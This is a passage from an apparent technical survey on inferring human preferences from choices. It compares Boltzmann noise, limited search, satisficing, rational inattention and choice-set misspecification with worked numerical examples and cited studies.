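Here pᵢ(b) is the probability that the person uses a search budget of b on this decision, and π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that someone with reward R takes action a after a search of that length. In the left-or-right example with a heuristic of zero, the probability of going right is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

The analyst does not know the reward or the distribution of budgets, and estimates both together by choosing the values that maximise

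Σ over people i and their decisions (s, a) of log [ Σ over b of pᵢ(b) × π(a | s, R, b) ]

Everyone can share one reward, such as winning at chess, while each person or group has its own distribution of budgets.

The analyst can compute the inner sum with one search, rather than a separate search for every possible budget, because Jacob and colleagues restrict the model to *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any moment and still give an answer. Their definition requires a sequence of intermediate results f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, where each result follows from the one before it with a fixed amount of work and is enough to select an action. A search with a budget of 20 therefore produces the results for budgets 1 to 19 along the way. Twenty separate searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units of work, but one search that saves its intermediate results takes 20.

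In the maze version, an agent chooses among five exits with different rewards. The heuristic value V of a position is a weighted average of the exits' rewards. Nearer exits count for more, and the distance ignores walls. With a budget of b, the agent finds the best position it can reach in b steps after starting with action a:

Q_b(s, a) = max of V(end of path), over paths of b steps that begin with a

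The agent then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q_b(s, a)). Going from b to b + 1 only requires adding the unexplored neighbours of the positions at the edge of the search. An agent with a small b may head for a valuable exit that is close in a straight line and get stuck at a wall. With a larger b, it can see that the wall is in the way.

Jacob and colleagues simulated five such agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly from the agents' moves. This was an easy test, because the agents searched in the way the budget model assumes. When they fitted a Boltzmann model to the same moves, the estimated inverse temperatures (β) did not differ significantly between the agents, even though the largest budget was twenty times the smallest. This shows that β is not a general measure of how much someone thinks.

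The same equation applies to other kinds of thinking. For a speaker choosing a word, b can be the number of rounds of reasoning about how a listener will understand it. For a chess player, b can be the number of positions that a search program adds to its tree of possible games.

One restriction is that pᵢ(b) belongs to a person or group and not to the particular decision. People may think harder about some positions than about others. Kim and colleagues allow for this with

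P(a | s) = Σ over h of p(h | s) × πʰ(a | s)

where πʰ is the policy of someone who adds up rewards explicitly for h steps, and the probability of each depth now depends on the situation. This lets a pedestrian look a different distance ahead when a car is close. The extra freedom has a cost, because the analyst has to estimate a rule for when people think harder as well as how hard they think.

### Satisficing and the options people consider

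When a person faces a long list of options rather than a long chain of consequences, the analyst needs a rule for when the person stops searching. The best-known rule is *satisficing*, introduced by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. The person decides what is good enough, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets that standard.

Say someone looking for a flat would score the three on offer 5, 7 and 9, and she takes the first one she sees that scores at least 7. If she sees them in the order 5, 7, 9, she takes the 7 and never visits the best one. If every order is equally likely, she takes the 7 half the time and the 9 half the time, and she never takes the 5. The Boltzmann model at β = 1 instead predicts that she takes the best flat about 87% of the time, the middle one about 12% and the worst under 2%.

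The gap between 7 and 9 doesn't affect which flat the satisficer chooses, because both are good enough. That depends on which flat she sees first and where she sets her standard. If she raises it to 9, she always ends up in the best flat, and if she lowers it to 5, she takes whichever flat comes first.

In *Choice by iterative search*, Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2013) study a broader family of rules in which each option can lead the person to others. For example, a shopper opens one phone's page and sees suggested alternatives. She moves to the best phone she has seen so far, looks at the suggestions there, and repeats this until no suggestion is better. She then buys the best phone she has seen, with no random error.

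Such a shopper's choice can depend on whether a phone she doesn't buy is available. Suppose she starts at the worst of three phones. Its page suggests only the middle one, and the middle one's page suggests the best. She follows these suggestions and buys the best phone. If the middle one sells out, she never hears of the best and stays with the worst. Removing the middle phone therefore reverses her choice between the other two, whereas in the Boltzmann model, removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged.

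Masatlioglu and Nakajima also show that if the shopper starts at phone A and buys phone B, an observer can conclude that she prefers B to A, since she considered both. If she starts at A and buys A, the observer learns nothing about her preferences, because she may not have looked at any other phone. Under standard theory, the observer would conclude that she prefers A to every other phone in the shop.

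### What limited search predicts

All these models imply that errors depend on how hard the best option is to find, even when its value stays the same. Moving the payment of 5 from step three to step six leaves its value unchanged for a patient person, but fewer of her searches will reach it. Adding more moves at each position has a similar effect. With two moves at each position, there are 14 positions within three steps, so someone who can examine 20 can look at all of them, but with four moves there are 84. The Boltzmann model with a fixed β predicts no change in either case.

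This prediction assumes a fixed search budget, but people often adjust theirs. In the puzzles used in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people's first plans mostly resembled those of a planner that searched only as deep as the puzzle required. If a person's budget grows with the difficulty, she will take longer but need not make more errors. A test therefore has to hold thinking time fixed or measure it.

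Limited search also pushes errors in a particular direction. The person in the worked example misses late payments and never early ones. Where she stops looking determines what she misses, so a different stopping rule produces a different bias:

- Huys and colleagues proposed that people tend to stop following a line as soon as they come to a large loss. Such people will miss a gain that lies behind the loss, even if it more than makes up for it.
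- *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes players of k-in-a-row games who concentrate on the winning sequences that their own last move has opened up. This saves a great deal of search, but it makes them blind to the opponent's winning moves.

Random slips around the true values would sometimes make people too bold about losses and sometimes too timid.

More time and more skill should reduce these errors. If extra time raises the share of decisions that reach depth three from 20% to 60%, the person goes right 60% of the time. In chess, Jacob and colleagues inferred larger search budgets for stronger players and slower games. Letting β increase with time can reproduce some of this pattern, but no such increase can take someone from going right 20% of the time to 60%.

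Extra search helps only when it reaches an outcome that matters to the choice. In the worked example with a heuristic of zero, searching two steps instead of one changes nothing, but searching three reverses the choice. Skill is harder to interpret because a strong player may search further or judge positions better, so Holton and colleagues estimate the two separately.

### Most search models still contain noise

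Few of these models rely on limited search alone. Huys and colleagues compute values from a shortened search and then put them through the Boltzmann formula. Collins and colleagues do the same after their one-step search, as do Jacob and colleagues in the maze. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applies a later version of the maze planner to people stacking lettered blocks into words. This version makes the search deterministic and adds randomness when the agent picks an action.

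In the four-in-a-row model, Holton and colleagues add random error to the heuristic value of each position and let the simulated player overlook features of the board, such as three pieces in a row. Both are forms of computational noise. The model also occasionally makes a completely random move, which is selection noise, though they note that this is mostly for numerical stability. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* explains that the model needs the random error and the overlooked features to make mistakes like a person's.

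As in the Boltzmann model, noise also keeps a single unexpected choice from ruling out a person's true reward. The usual compromise combines the two sources of error:

P(a | s) = Σ over b of p(b) × exp(β Q_b(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β Q_b(s, a′))

If every search is complete, Q_b is the true value and the model reduces to the Boltzmann model. If β is infinite, all errors come from the limits on search. Most fitted models lie between these cases, so the two accounts of error differ in how much of a person's inconsistency they attribute to the search rather than the final choice.

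An analyst cannot settle that division from a single choice frequency. Suppose the person who reaches depth three in 20% of her decisions has a β of 1. When she sees only the 2, she goes right 12% of the time by accident, and when she also sees the 5, she goes right 95% of the time. Overall, she goes right in about 29% of her decisions. Someone who never looks far enough to see the 5 and chooses more erratically, with a β of 0.45, also goes right about 29% of the time. An analyst could tell them apart by increasing the later payment. If it were 50 instead of 5, the first person would go right slightly more often, while the second would go right just as often as before.

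## When random choice and a limited budget give the same formula

A person who stops thinking early can make exactly the choices that the Boltzmann model explains as random error. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived this result using mathematics from physics. The person in their model starts with a *default policy*, q(a), the probability that she would choose option a without thinking. Thinking lets her shift probability towards better options, but it takes more effort the further she moves from the default.

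### The price of leaving the default

Ortega and Braun measure the distance between her final policy p and the default with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

If she ends up choosing as she would have by default, the divergence is zero. Going from an even choice among eight options to certainty about one of them has a divergence of log 8, which is three times log 2 because getting from eight options to one takes three halvings. The logarithm follows if the effort needed to reach an outcome depends only on the outcome's probability, is greater for rarer outcomes, and is the same whether the options are narrowed down in one step or two.

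She then chooses p to maximise her average value minus the cost of thinking:

Σ p(a) v(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here 1/β is the price of one unit of information, expressed in units of value. At the best policy, she cannot gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. That means v(a) − (1/β) log(p(a) / q(a)) must be the same number for every option. Calling that number c and solving for p(a) gives p(a) = q(a) exp(β(v(a) − c)), and since the probabilities must add up to one,

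P(a) = q(a) exp(β v(a)) / Σ q(b) exp(β v(b))

If the default gives every option the same probability, the q terms cancel and the Boltzmann formula remains. The derivation does not assume Gumbel noise or Luce's axiom.

Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the default is to pick each with equal probability. Without thinking, a person gets 1 on average. At β = 1, her choice probabilities diverge from the default by 0.27 (using natural logarithms) and she gets 1.58 on average. At β = 3, the divergence is 0.89 and she gets 1.95. The first 0.27 units of information therefore add 0.58 to her average, and the next 0.62 add only 0.37.

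The same numbers can also describe a fixed limit on information. If she can use at most 0.27 units of information on this menu, her best policy is the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, and with 0.89 units it is the rule at β = 3. Cundy and Filan use this reading to justify the Boltzmann model in inverse reinforcement learning. They interpret β as the energy a person can use to find out which actions are good.

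But a fixed penalty per unit of thinking and a fixed limit on thinking can predict different choices when the menu changes. If all three values are multiplied by ten, a person with a limit of 0.27 makes the same choices as before, so her β falls from 1 to 0.1. A person with the same penalty as before keeps her β of 1 and picks the best option over 99.99% of the time, because the larger differences in value justify the extra thinking.

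The derivation also seems to assume knowledge the person lacks. To find the best trade-off, she would need to know every option's value, and then she could just take the best option. Ortega and Braun agree that solving the trade-off would be harder than the original problem, but in their account she doesn't solve it. She searches at random until her resources run out, and an observer describes the outcome as a trade-off. Whether the formula holds depends on how she searches.

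### Drawing options until one is good enough

One kind of search, called *rejection sampling*, gives the formula exactly. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the person draws an option from her default and accepts it with probability exp(β(v(a) − v_max)), where v_max is the best value on the menu. If she rejects it, she draws again.

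If the options have values 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, she accepts the best option every time she draws it, the middle one 37% of the time and the worst one 14% of the time. About half her draws end in acceptance, so she makes 2.0 draws on average. At β = 3 she is pickier and averages 2.9 draws.

To see why the result is exact, take a single draw. The probability that it produces option a and that she accepts it is

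q(a) × exp(β v(a)) × exp(−β v_max)

The last factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect their relative chances. The product of the first two is the numerator of the weighted Boltzmann formula.

This is satisficing with a soft standard. She never compares two options, and her mistakes come partly from which options come to mind and partly from what she is willing to settle for. She needs some idea of how good the best option could be. If she wrongly thinks that something worth 4 might turn up, her choices at β = 1 still follow the formula, but she makes about 15 draws instead of two. If she wrongly thinks that 1 is the best she can hope for, she takes the middle and best options whenever she sees them. She then picks each of them 42% of the time, so her choices no longer follow the Boltzmann formula.

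### Taking the best of two

Under a different budget of about the same size, she makes exactly two draws from the uniform default, possibly drawing the same option twice, and keeps the better one. She misses the best option only if both draws miss it, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9, and ends up with the worst only if she draws it twice, which has probability 1/9.

| Search | Average draws | Picks the option worth 0 | Picks the option worth 1 | Picks the option worth 2 |
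|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, β = 1 | 2.0 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Accept or reject, β = 3 | 2.9 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
| Best of two draws | 2 | 11% (1/9) | 33% (3/9) | 56% (5/9) |

No single β produces the last row. The best and middle options are one unit apart and their odds are 5 to 3, which requires a β of 0.51. The middle and worst are also one unit apart, but their odds are 3 to 1, which requires a β of 1.10.

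Best-of-two choice depends only on the ranking of the options. If the best were worth 200 instead of 2, she would still pick it 56% of the time, whereas the person who accepts or rejects at β = 1 would almost always pick it. An analyst who doesn't know the values and fits a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would estimate them as 0, 1.10 and 1.61. The model would fit her choices perfectly, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that she likes the middle option almost as much as the best one.

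Ortega and Braun use the best of m draws to illustrate their theory, and prove that its choice probabilities approach those of a weighted Boltzmann rule with β = m as m grows. In a finite menu, however, both rules pick the best option nearly every time when m is large, so they agree mainly where there are few mistakes to explain. When m is small, the probability of choosing an option from the draws depends on how many of the alternatives it beats. Ortega and Braun's formula for a continuous range of options implies that, with three draws and equal default probabilities, a person is four times as likely to choose an option that beats 80% of the others as one that beats 40%, however large or small the difference in value.

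### Choosing what to find out

Economists reached a similar formula from the study of attention. In *rational inattention* models, a person doesn't know what her options are worth, can learn about them at a cost, and decides for herself what to learn. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, measure the cost by how much the learning reduces her uncertainty. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions she has to ask. If λ is the price per unit, her best strategy leads to

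P(a | v) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

This is Ortega and Braun's formula with β = 1/λ, except that the default P₀ comes out of the optimisation instead of being assumed. P₀(a) is how often she chooses option a on average, over all the situations she thinks she might be in. When she can't tell the options apart before she starts asking questions, P₀ is uniform and her choices follow the plain Boltzmann formula.

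That origin affects how choices respond to a change in the menu. Ortega and Braun's rule avoids the red bus/blue bus paradox if the analyst splits the bus's default probability between the two colours, but the rule doesn't require this split. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person treats duplicates as one option if she knows they are duplicates. If two buses are only partly alike, she adjusts her attention to how alike they are. In one of their examples, a train is worth ½ for sure, and each bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. If the buses are always equally fast, she takes a bus half the time. If exactly one of them is fast, she puts all her effort into finding out which, and never takes the train.

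Adding an option can even make her more likely to choose one that was already there. In an investment version of their example, a bond pays ½ for sure, and a share pays 1 in a boom and nothing in a recession. A recession is likely enough that she buys the bond without reading the news. Then someone offers her a third investment that pays a large sum in a recession and loses as much in a boom. Now the news is worth reading, and when it points to a boom, she buys the share. In a Boltzmann model with fixed values and a fixed β, as in any model where people choose the option with the highest noisy value, a new option can only take probability away from the old ones.

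An economist who studied the chooser in one menu of similar-looking options would find the Boltzmann formula, but one who studied her across several menus might find that it fails. Matějka and McKay also note that a fixed capacity for information would give the same formula within a problem but predict different changes in behaviour between problems. If each unit of information instead lowers her payoff by a set amount, she gathers more of it when the stakes are high, which she can't do with a fixed capacity.

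### Why one sample may be enough

If thinking takes time and effort, a reasonable person may do very little of it, and *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) calculates how little. In its model, people sample imagined states of the world rather than options. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines possible traffic conditions for today, drawing each in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and takes the route that is faster in most of them.

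Suppose the bridge is the faster route on 70% of days like this one. A driver who considered every scenario would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who imagines a single scenario each day takes the bridge on 70% of days and is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Psychologists call the second driver's pattern *probability matching*, and it looks like a basic mistake.

Deciding from one sample looks better once samples take time. Vul and colleagues average over easy and hard decisions by assuming that the probability that a given option is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A guess is then right 50% of the time, a choice based on one sample 67%, one based on three samples 70%, and one based on unlimited samples 75%. Suppose acting takes five seconds, each sample takes one second, and a right answer wins a point while a wrong one loses a point. With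 one sample per decision, a person makes ten decisions a minute and gains 3.3 points on average. With three samples, she makes 7.5 decisions and gains 3.0. Vul and colleagues find that with these payoffs, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as taking a sample.

Their analysis contains another exact match with the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the driver keeps imagining scenarios until one route is ahead by T. If the bridge is faster with probability p, she takes it with probability

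p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = T and log p in place of the value. At p = 0.7, she takes the bridge 70% of the time if she needs a lead of one, 84% if she needs two and 93% if she needs three. Here β is a stopping rule, the lead she needs before she chooses. But it multiplies the logarithm of a probability of being right, not the number of minutes saved, so an analyst who put minutes into the formula would again get the wrong values.

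Vul and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that people sample in this way. More than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven new ones. Each person's seven answers were consistent with one another, as though the person had picked one or a few rules at random and applied them throughout. Independent random errors on each answer would not produce that pattern.

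Their evidence that people adjust the number of samples is weaker. For 25 studies of probability matching, they estimated an effective number of samples from how consistently people chose the better option. This number rose with the amount of money at stake (a correlation of 0.61 between the logarithms). That fits their theory, but a Boltzmann chooser with a fixed β would also choose more consistently when the payoffs were larger.

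### Giving people more time

A more direct test is to change the budget and see whether β changes too. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, did this with 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed a ring of six patches, each made of black and white circles. Participants had to colour three circles in the middle black or white so that every patch matched in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After practising on four puzzles with ten seconds for each attempt, participants did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They didn't know in advance how long a trial would last, and they could change their answer until it ended.

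Ortega and Stocker fitted the weighted Boltzmann rule to each person, using how often that person gave each answer overall as the default. They estimated one β for each time limit and a separate set of values for each puzzle, and assumed that the values were the same under every time limit.

The model fitted well, with an average divergence of 0.035 bits between the predicted and actual choice frequencies, compared with 0.050 bits for a Boltzmann model without a default. When time was short, people fell back on answers that had often been right before, or on making all three circles the same colour, whereas the model without a default predicts that they will guess more evenly as β falls. β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time limit, so each doubling of the time increased β by about the same amount.

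This is good evidence that β can track a budget when the problem stays the same. The only rival model Ortega and Stocker fitted was the Boltzmann model without a default, so their results don't support any particular kind of search.

Fitting separate values for each puzzle can also make difficulty look like preference. The test trials included a fifth puzzle that nobody had practised, although it was just the most common practice puzzle with the colours swapped. Its fitted values were nearly flat, as if people hardly cared which answer they gave. Presumably they wanted to solve it as much as the others but couldn't find the answer in time. The model had a parameter for time but none for difficulty, so the difficulty affected the fitted values instead.

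### The same person with a harder problem

The information cost cannot supply the missing measure of difficulty, because it measures how far a choice moves from the default, not how much work the move takes. In both the choice between £408 and £407 and the harder version that shows £408 as 17 × 24, going from an even default to the right answer 95% of the time has a divergence of 0.49. But the harder version takes mental arithmetic, while the original takes only a glance. To fit both with one formula, the analyst has to put more weight on the information cost in the harder version by giving it a lower β.

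Counting draws instead doesn't keep β fixed either. Suppose one option is worth 2, all the others are worth nothing, and the default is uniform. With two options and β = 3, a person who accepts or rejects options one at a time needs two draws on average and finds the good one over 99% of the time. With a thousand options and the same β, she needs 288 draws on average and finds it 29% of the time. If she is limited to two draws on average, β must fall to 0.35, and she finds it once in 500 attempts. A temperature can therefore summarise a search budget within one menu, but the analyst can use it for easier or harder problems only if it is allowed to vary and there is some way to predict how.

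Another possibility is to put the difficulty into the default. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) do so in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, a paper about AI assistants that suggest changes for a user to accept or reject. A sweeping rewrite of a program may be an improvement and still be too much work to check, so the default leans further towards rejection the larger the change. The log-odds of acceptance are

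β × (gain in value − ρ × penalty for distance)

where ρ says how hard this user finds it to evaluate large changes. With β = 1, ρ = 0.3 and a penalty equal to the distance squared, a user accepts a change worth 3 at distance one 94% of the time, but a better change worth 5 at distance four only 55% of the time. An assistant that ignored the penalty would take the second user response as lukewarm interest.

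In simulations where suggestions were hard to check, an assistant that planned ahead with this model led users to their preferred result in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 21.5% for one that used the same model but considered only the next suggestion. When checking was easy, planning ahead brought no benefit. The simulated users responded according to the formula that the assistant assumed, so Zhu and colleagues show how much the model helps if it is correct. Real users might not follow that formula, since they may find a small change in a tangled program harder to check than a large one in a tidy program.

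A default can also explain a mistake that the plain Boltzmann model cannot. The person who can go left for 2 now or right for 5 later goes right only 20% of the time, because few of her searches reach the later payment. With a β of 0.5 and a default probability of about 5% for going right, the weighted formula gives the same 20%.

But the match holds only while the payoffs stay fixed. If the later payment rises from 5 to 15, the weighted formula predicts that the person will go right 97% of the time, but she still does so 20% of the time because her search rarely gets that far. To fit her choices, the analyst would have to cut β from 0.5 to about 0.12, even though she is thinking as hard as before.

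## How the choice of error model changes the inferred preferences

An analyst can use a lower β to model a harder problem, but only if they know which problems are hard. Otherwise, they will mistake the effects of difficulty for preferences, as a constructed example with two shops shows.

### Two shops and a maze of alleys

A woman new to a town with two grocers would, on full reflection, much rather use the better one. She makes 100 trips from the market square, where a straight street leads to the better shop, and 100 from the station, where the walk to it is just as long but goes through alleys full of dead ends. The worse shop is easy to find from both places. She goes to the better shop on 95 of the trips from the square and 30 of the trips from the station.

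Suppose an analyst fits a single Boltzmann model to all 200 trips, with Δ as the difference in value between the shops. The shopper chose the better shop 125 times and the worse one 75 times, so the best fit is βΔ = ln(125/75) = 0.51, a weak preference. The model then predicts that she will choose the better shop 62.5% of the time from either starting point, which is far below her actual rate from the square and far above her actual rate from the station.

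The estimate also depends on where she starts. It would be ln(95/5) = 2.94 using only trips from the square, and ln(30/70) = −0.85 using only trips from the station, which would imply that she prefers the worse shop. If more than about 69% of her trips began at the station, the pooled estimate would be negative too. With 20,000 trips in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 0.51, but with a narrower confidence interval.

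A search-budget model treats the two starting points differently. The trips from the square give a slip rate of 5%. From the station, the shopper finds the way to the better shop with probability s and then goes there 95% of the time. If her search fails she heads for the worse shop, and 5% of the time she ends up at the better one by accident. Her overall share is then 0.95s + 0.05(1 − s), which equals 30% if s is 0.28. So the analyst concludes that she strongly prefers the better shop but finds the way through the alleys only about 28% of the time. (If she could never end up there by accident, s would be 32%.)

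Log loss is one way to compare the models. It is the sum, over all her trips, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what she did. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If one model's log loss is one nat lower than another's, it gave the whole set of choices about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| Model | Inferred preference for the better shop (βΔ) | Predicted share from the square | Predicted share from the station | Log loss |
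|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Boltzmann model for all trips | 0.51 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 132 |
| Boltzmann with a separate β (zero or more) for each start | 2.94 from the square, 0 from the station | 95% | 50% | 89 |
| Search budget with 5% slips | 2.94 | 95% | 30% | 81 |
| Boltzmann with a dislike of mazes | 2.94, minus 3.79 for the alleys | 95% | 30% | 81 |

Giving each starting point its own β recovers the right preference, but the model still cannot predict that she chooses her preferred option less than 50% of the time, because the share is 50% at β = 0 and rises with β. The budget model has the same number of free parameters, and its log-likelihood is 8 nats higher, so it gives her choices about 3,700 times the probability.

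Suppose each extra minute of walking lowers a shop's value to her by 0.1 on this scale. The pooled estimate would then imply that the better shop is worth about five extra minutes of walking to her, while the budget model would imply 29.

An analyst could, however, keep the Boltzmann model and add a penalty for how much the shopper dislikes walking through a maze of alleys, as in the last row of the table. A penalty of 3.79 fits the 200 trips exactly as well as the search budget does. If her search fails, directions through the alleys should raise her share from 30% to 95%, but if she hates alleys, directions will have no effect. These 200 choices cannot distinguish the two models, an example of the general result that behaviour alone does not determine both planner and reward.

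### Worse than not looking

A wrong error model can leave an analyst worse off than having no data. Suppose the analyst sees only the trips from the station and starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper prefers the better shop by 2.94 or the worse shop by 2.94. Under the Boltzmann model, each visit to a shop raises the odds that she prefers it by a factor of 19. After 70 visits to the worse shop and 30 to the better one, the odds are 19⁴⁰, or about 10⁵¹, to one that she prefers the worse shop. The log loss on the true hypothesis is 118 nats. An analyst who ignored her behaviour and stayed at even odds would have a log loss of 0.69 nats.

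Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, looked for the same effect across many kinds of bias. They simulated the people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to score an inference against it. Each of their 20 random environments had ten states, with two actions per state. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate rewards. A simulated person with a known bias acted for up to 30 steps, and an observer updated the probability of each candidate. An observer who gave all 64 the same probability would have a log loss of 4.16.

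Chan and colleagues found that observers who wrongly assumed a Boltzmann planner could infer preferences less accurately than observers who kept their prior. The loss of accuracy from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases that the observer modelled correctly.

In one of their cases, a simulated person on a small grid could walk to either of two rewards but planned at most four steps ahead, so she went to the only reward within that range. A Boltzmann planner would take the same path only if that reward were nearly as large as the other, or larger. An observer who assumed such a planner would therefore infer that the two rewards were close in value, even though the person had never compared them.

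### Why a short-sighted person can reveal more

In the same simulations, biased behaviour was often more informative than perfect behaviour when the observer used the correct model. Chan and colleagues tested eight biases, and all except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inferences than perfect planning.

Someone who never errs will always choose a prize worth 1 over nothing, and also a prize worth 3 over nothing, so an observer can't tell from these choices which prize she values more. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes the first prize 73% of the time and the second 95% of the time, so an observer who knows β can work out the values from the frequencies.

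Limited search depth has a similar effect when it makes behaviour depend on the reward. In another grid, a perfect planner always detoured around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards. A planner who looked five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything, so an observer could tell from her path whether it had any value to her.

Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. With a planning horizon of seven steps, the driver merged in much the same way under all four weights, and the observer learned almost nothing (0.004 nats out of a possible 1.39). With a horizon of three steps, a driver with a high weight on speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The observer then learned 0.70 nats, about half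 of the maximum.

But short-sightedness is not always informative about preferences. The driver who compares only the first stretch of road takes the main road whether or not she likes it, and in the random environments, extreme settings often made inference worse. The observer in the merging test also knew the planning horizon exactly, whereas nobody knows a real driver's horizon exactly.

An approximate model of a person's bias can still improve the inference. When the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon but the observer modelled her as discounting the future, the inference was significantly better than with a Boltzmann model, and the same was true when the two biases were swapped. But Chan and colleagues note that the observer needs a precise model of the bias to infer her preferences better than it could if she were perfectly rational.

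### How accurate the error model has to be

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters whether a small mismatch can badly distort the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this, measuring the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the analyst assumes.

The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like setting a dimmer switch between 0 and 1. Let θ be someone's favourite brightness. The analyst assumes that she tends to choose settings near θ, which is nearly right. But if she likes the dark, her choices also have a high probability density in a narrow range just below full brightness. The range can be so narrow that she hardly ever chooses a setting in it, so the divergence between the analyst's model and her actual behaviour is tiny. If the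 analyst observes only one setting and it is in that range, the analyst infers that she loves bright light.

Hong and colleagues show that such a person exists for any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible squared error. The observed actions are the ones she is most likely to take, so the error does not come from an unlucky sample. They regard the construction as contrived, since the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the analyst happens to see.

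Their encouraging result rules out such quirks. If θ* is the true list of reward parameters and θ̂ is the inferred one, then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence over the states the person visits)

Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the expected squared error. This requires both the real person and the assumed model to satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the log-probability of the action must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c.

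A planner who cannot see a distant reward fails the condition. One example is the person who can go left for 2 now or right for a payment at step three. With a search depth of two and a heuristic of zero, she goes right equally often whatever the later payment is. Her log-probability of going right is therefore constant in that payment and has no downward curvature, so no positive c satisfies the condition.

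Even if some of her searches reach the later payment, the curve of her log-probability of going right may not bend downwards as that payment rises. Suppose she reaches depth three in 20% of her decisions and then chooses with β = 1. Raising the payment from 0 to 1 increases the log-probability by 0.22, and raising it from 1 to 2 increases it by 0.27, whereas a downward bend requires the increases to shrink.

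The condition is hard for perfect planners to meet too, because in many states a given reward does not change the best action. But the proof uses the condition only on the sum of the log-probabilities of all the observed choices, so it would be enough for that sum to curve downwards. A person might meet this weaker requirement if she can see the reward from some of the states she visits. If she never sees it, she cannot meet the requirement, and no error model would let an analyst infer how much she wants it.

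Hong and colleagues give a version of the bound for short-sighted people, but they represent short-sightedness only as a lower discount factor, so it does not cover a planner who stops at a fixed depth. The bound is also loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, it allows a divergence of up to 1,200 nats. In their simulated grids, the actual divergence grew more slowly than the difference in discount factors, and smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors.

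Hong and colleagues also tested ten volunteers, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward parameter to infer was the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players. The estimate of the pad's position improved as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

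That is encouraging for gradual improvements to an error model. But a failed search can send someone to a different shop, while misjudging gravity changes a player's actions only gradually. If an analyst assumes that the shopper will choose the better shop from the station 95% of the time, the divergence from her real choices there is 1.5 nats, which is large enough that the bound permits a large error.

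### Options the person never saw

The analyst also has to decide which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her consideration set contained only the expensive bag, so she made no error in comparing the two.

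To test how much harm it does to assume the wrong list of options, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids with patches of lava. Each person picked the best route from her own list, while a robot assumed she had chosen from a different list. They measured regret, the reward lost because the robot used the wrong list instead of the right one.

Some mismatches between the person's list of routes and the robot's were harmless on average. Suppose the best route is on both lists, and one list contains everything on the other. The person would pick the same route from either. Mean regret is 0.04 if the robot assumes too few options and −0.04 if it assumes too many. Assuming too many helps slightly because the robot correctly infers that the person prefers the chosen route to the extra options as well. If the longer list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the two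 effects cancel exactly.

Limited search usually creates a different mismatch. The person overlooks the best option, but the robot's list includes it and everything she considered. Mean regret with this mismatch was 0.23, and the worst case was 1.64.

The largest losses came when the lists partly overlapped and the best route was only on the robot's list. Mean regret was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7. In one example, the person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she had rejected. Her choice was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long routes.

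Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, since a robot whose list includes the rejected options cannot mistake the person's choice for the worst one. This is sensible protection against extreme errors, but it helps less with the peanut mistake, because a long list is more likely to include something the person never noticed. Their lists were also mostly random samples of sensible routes, whereas people overlook things for reasons such as dull packaging.

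Under one more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered routes that never went there, one of which avoided the lava altogether. That small difference led to a regret of 0.67.

### Repairing the Boltzmann model with a fitted β

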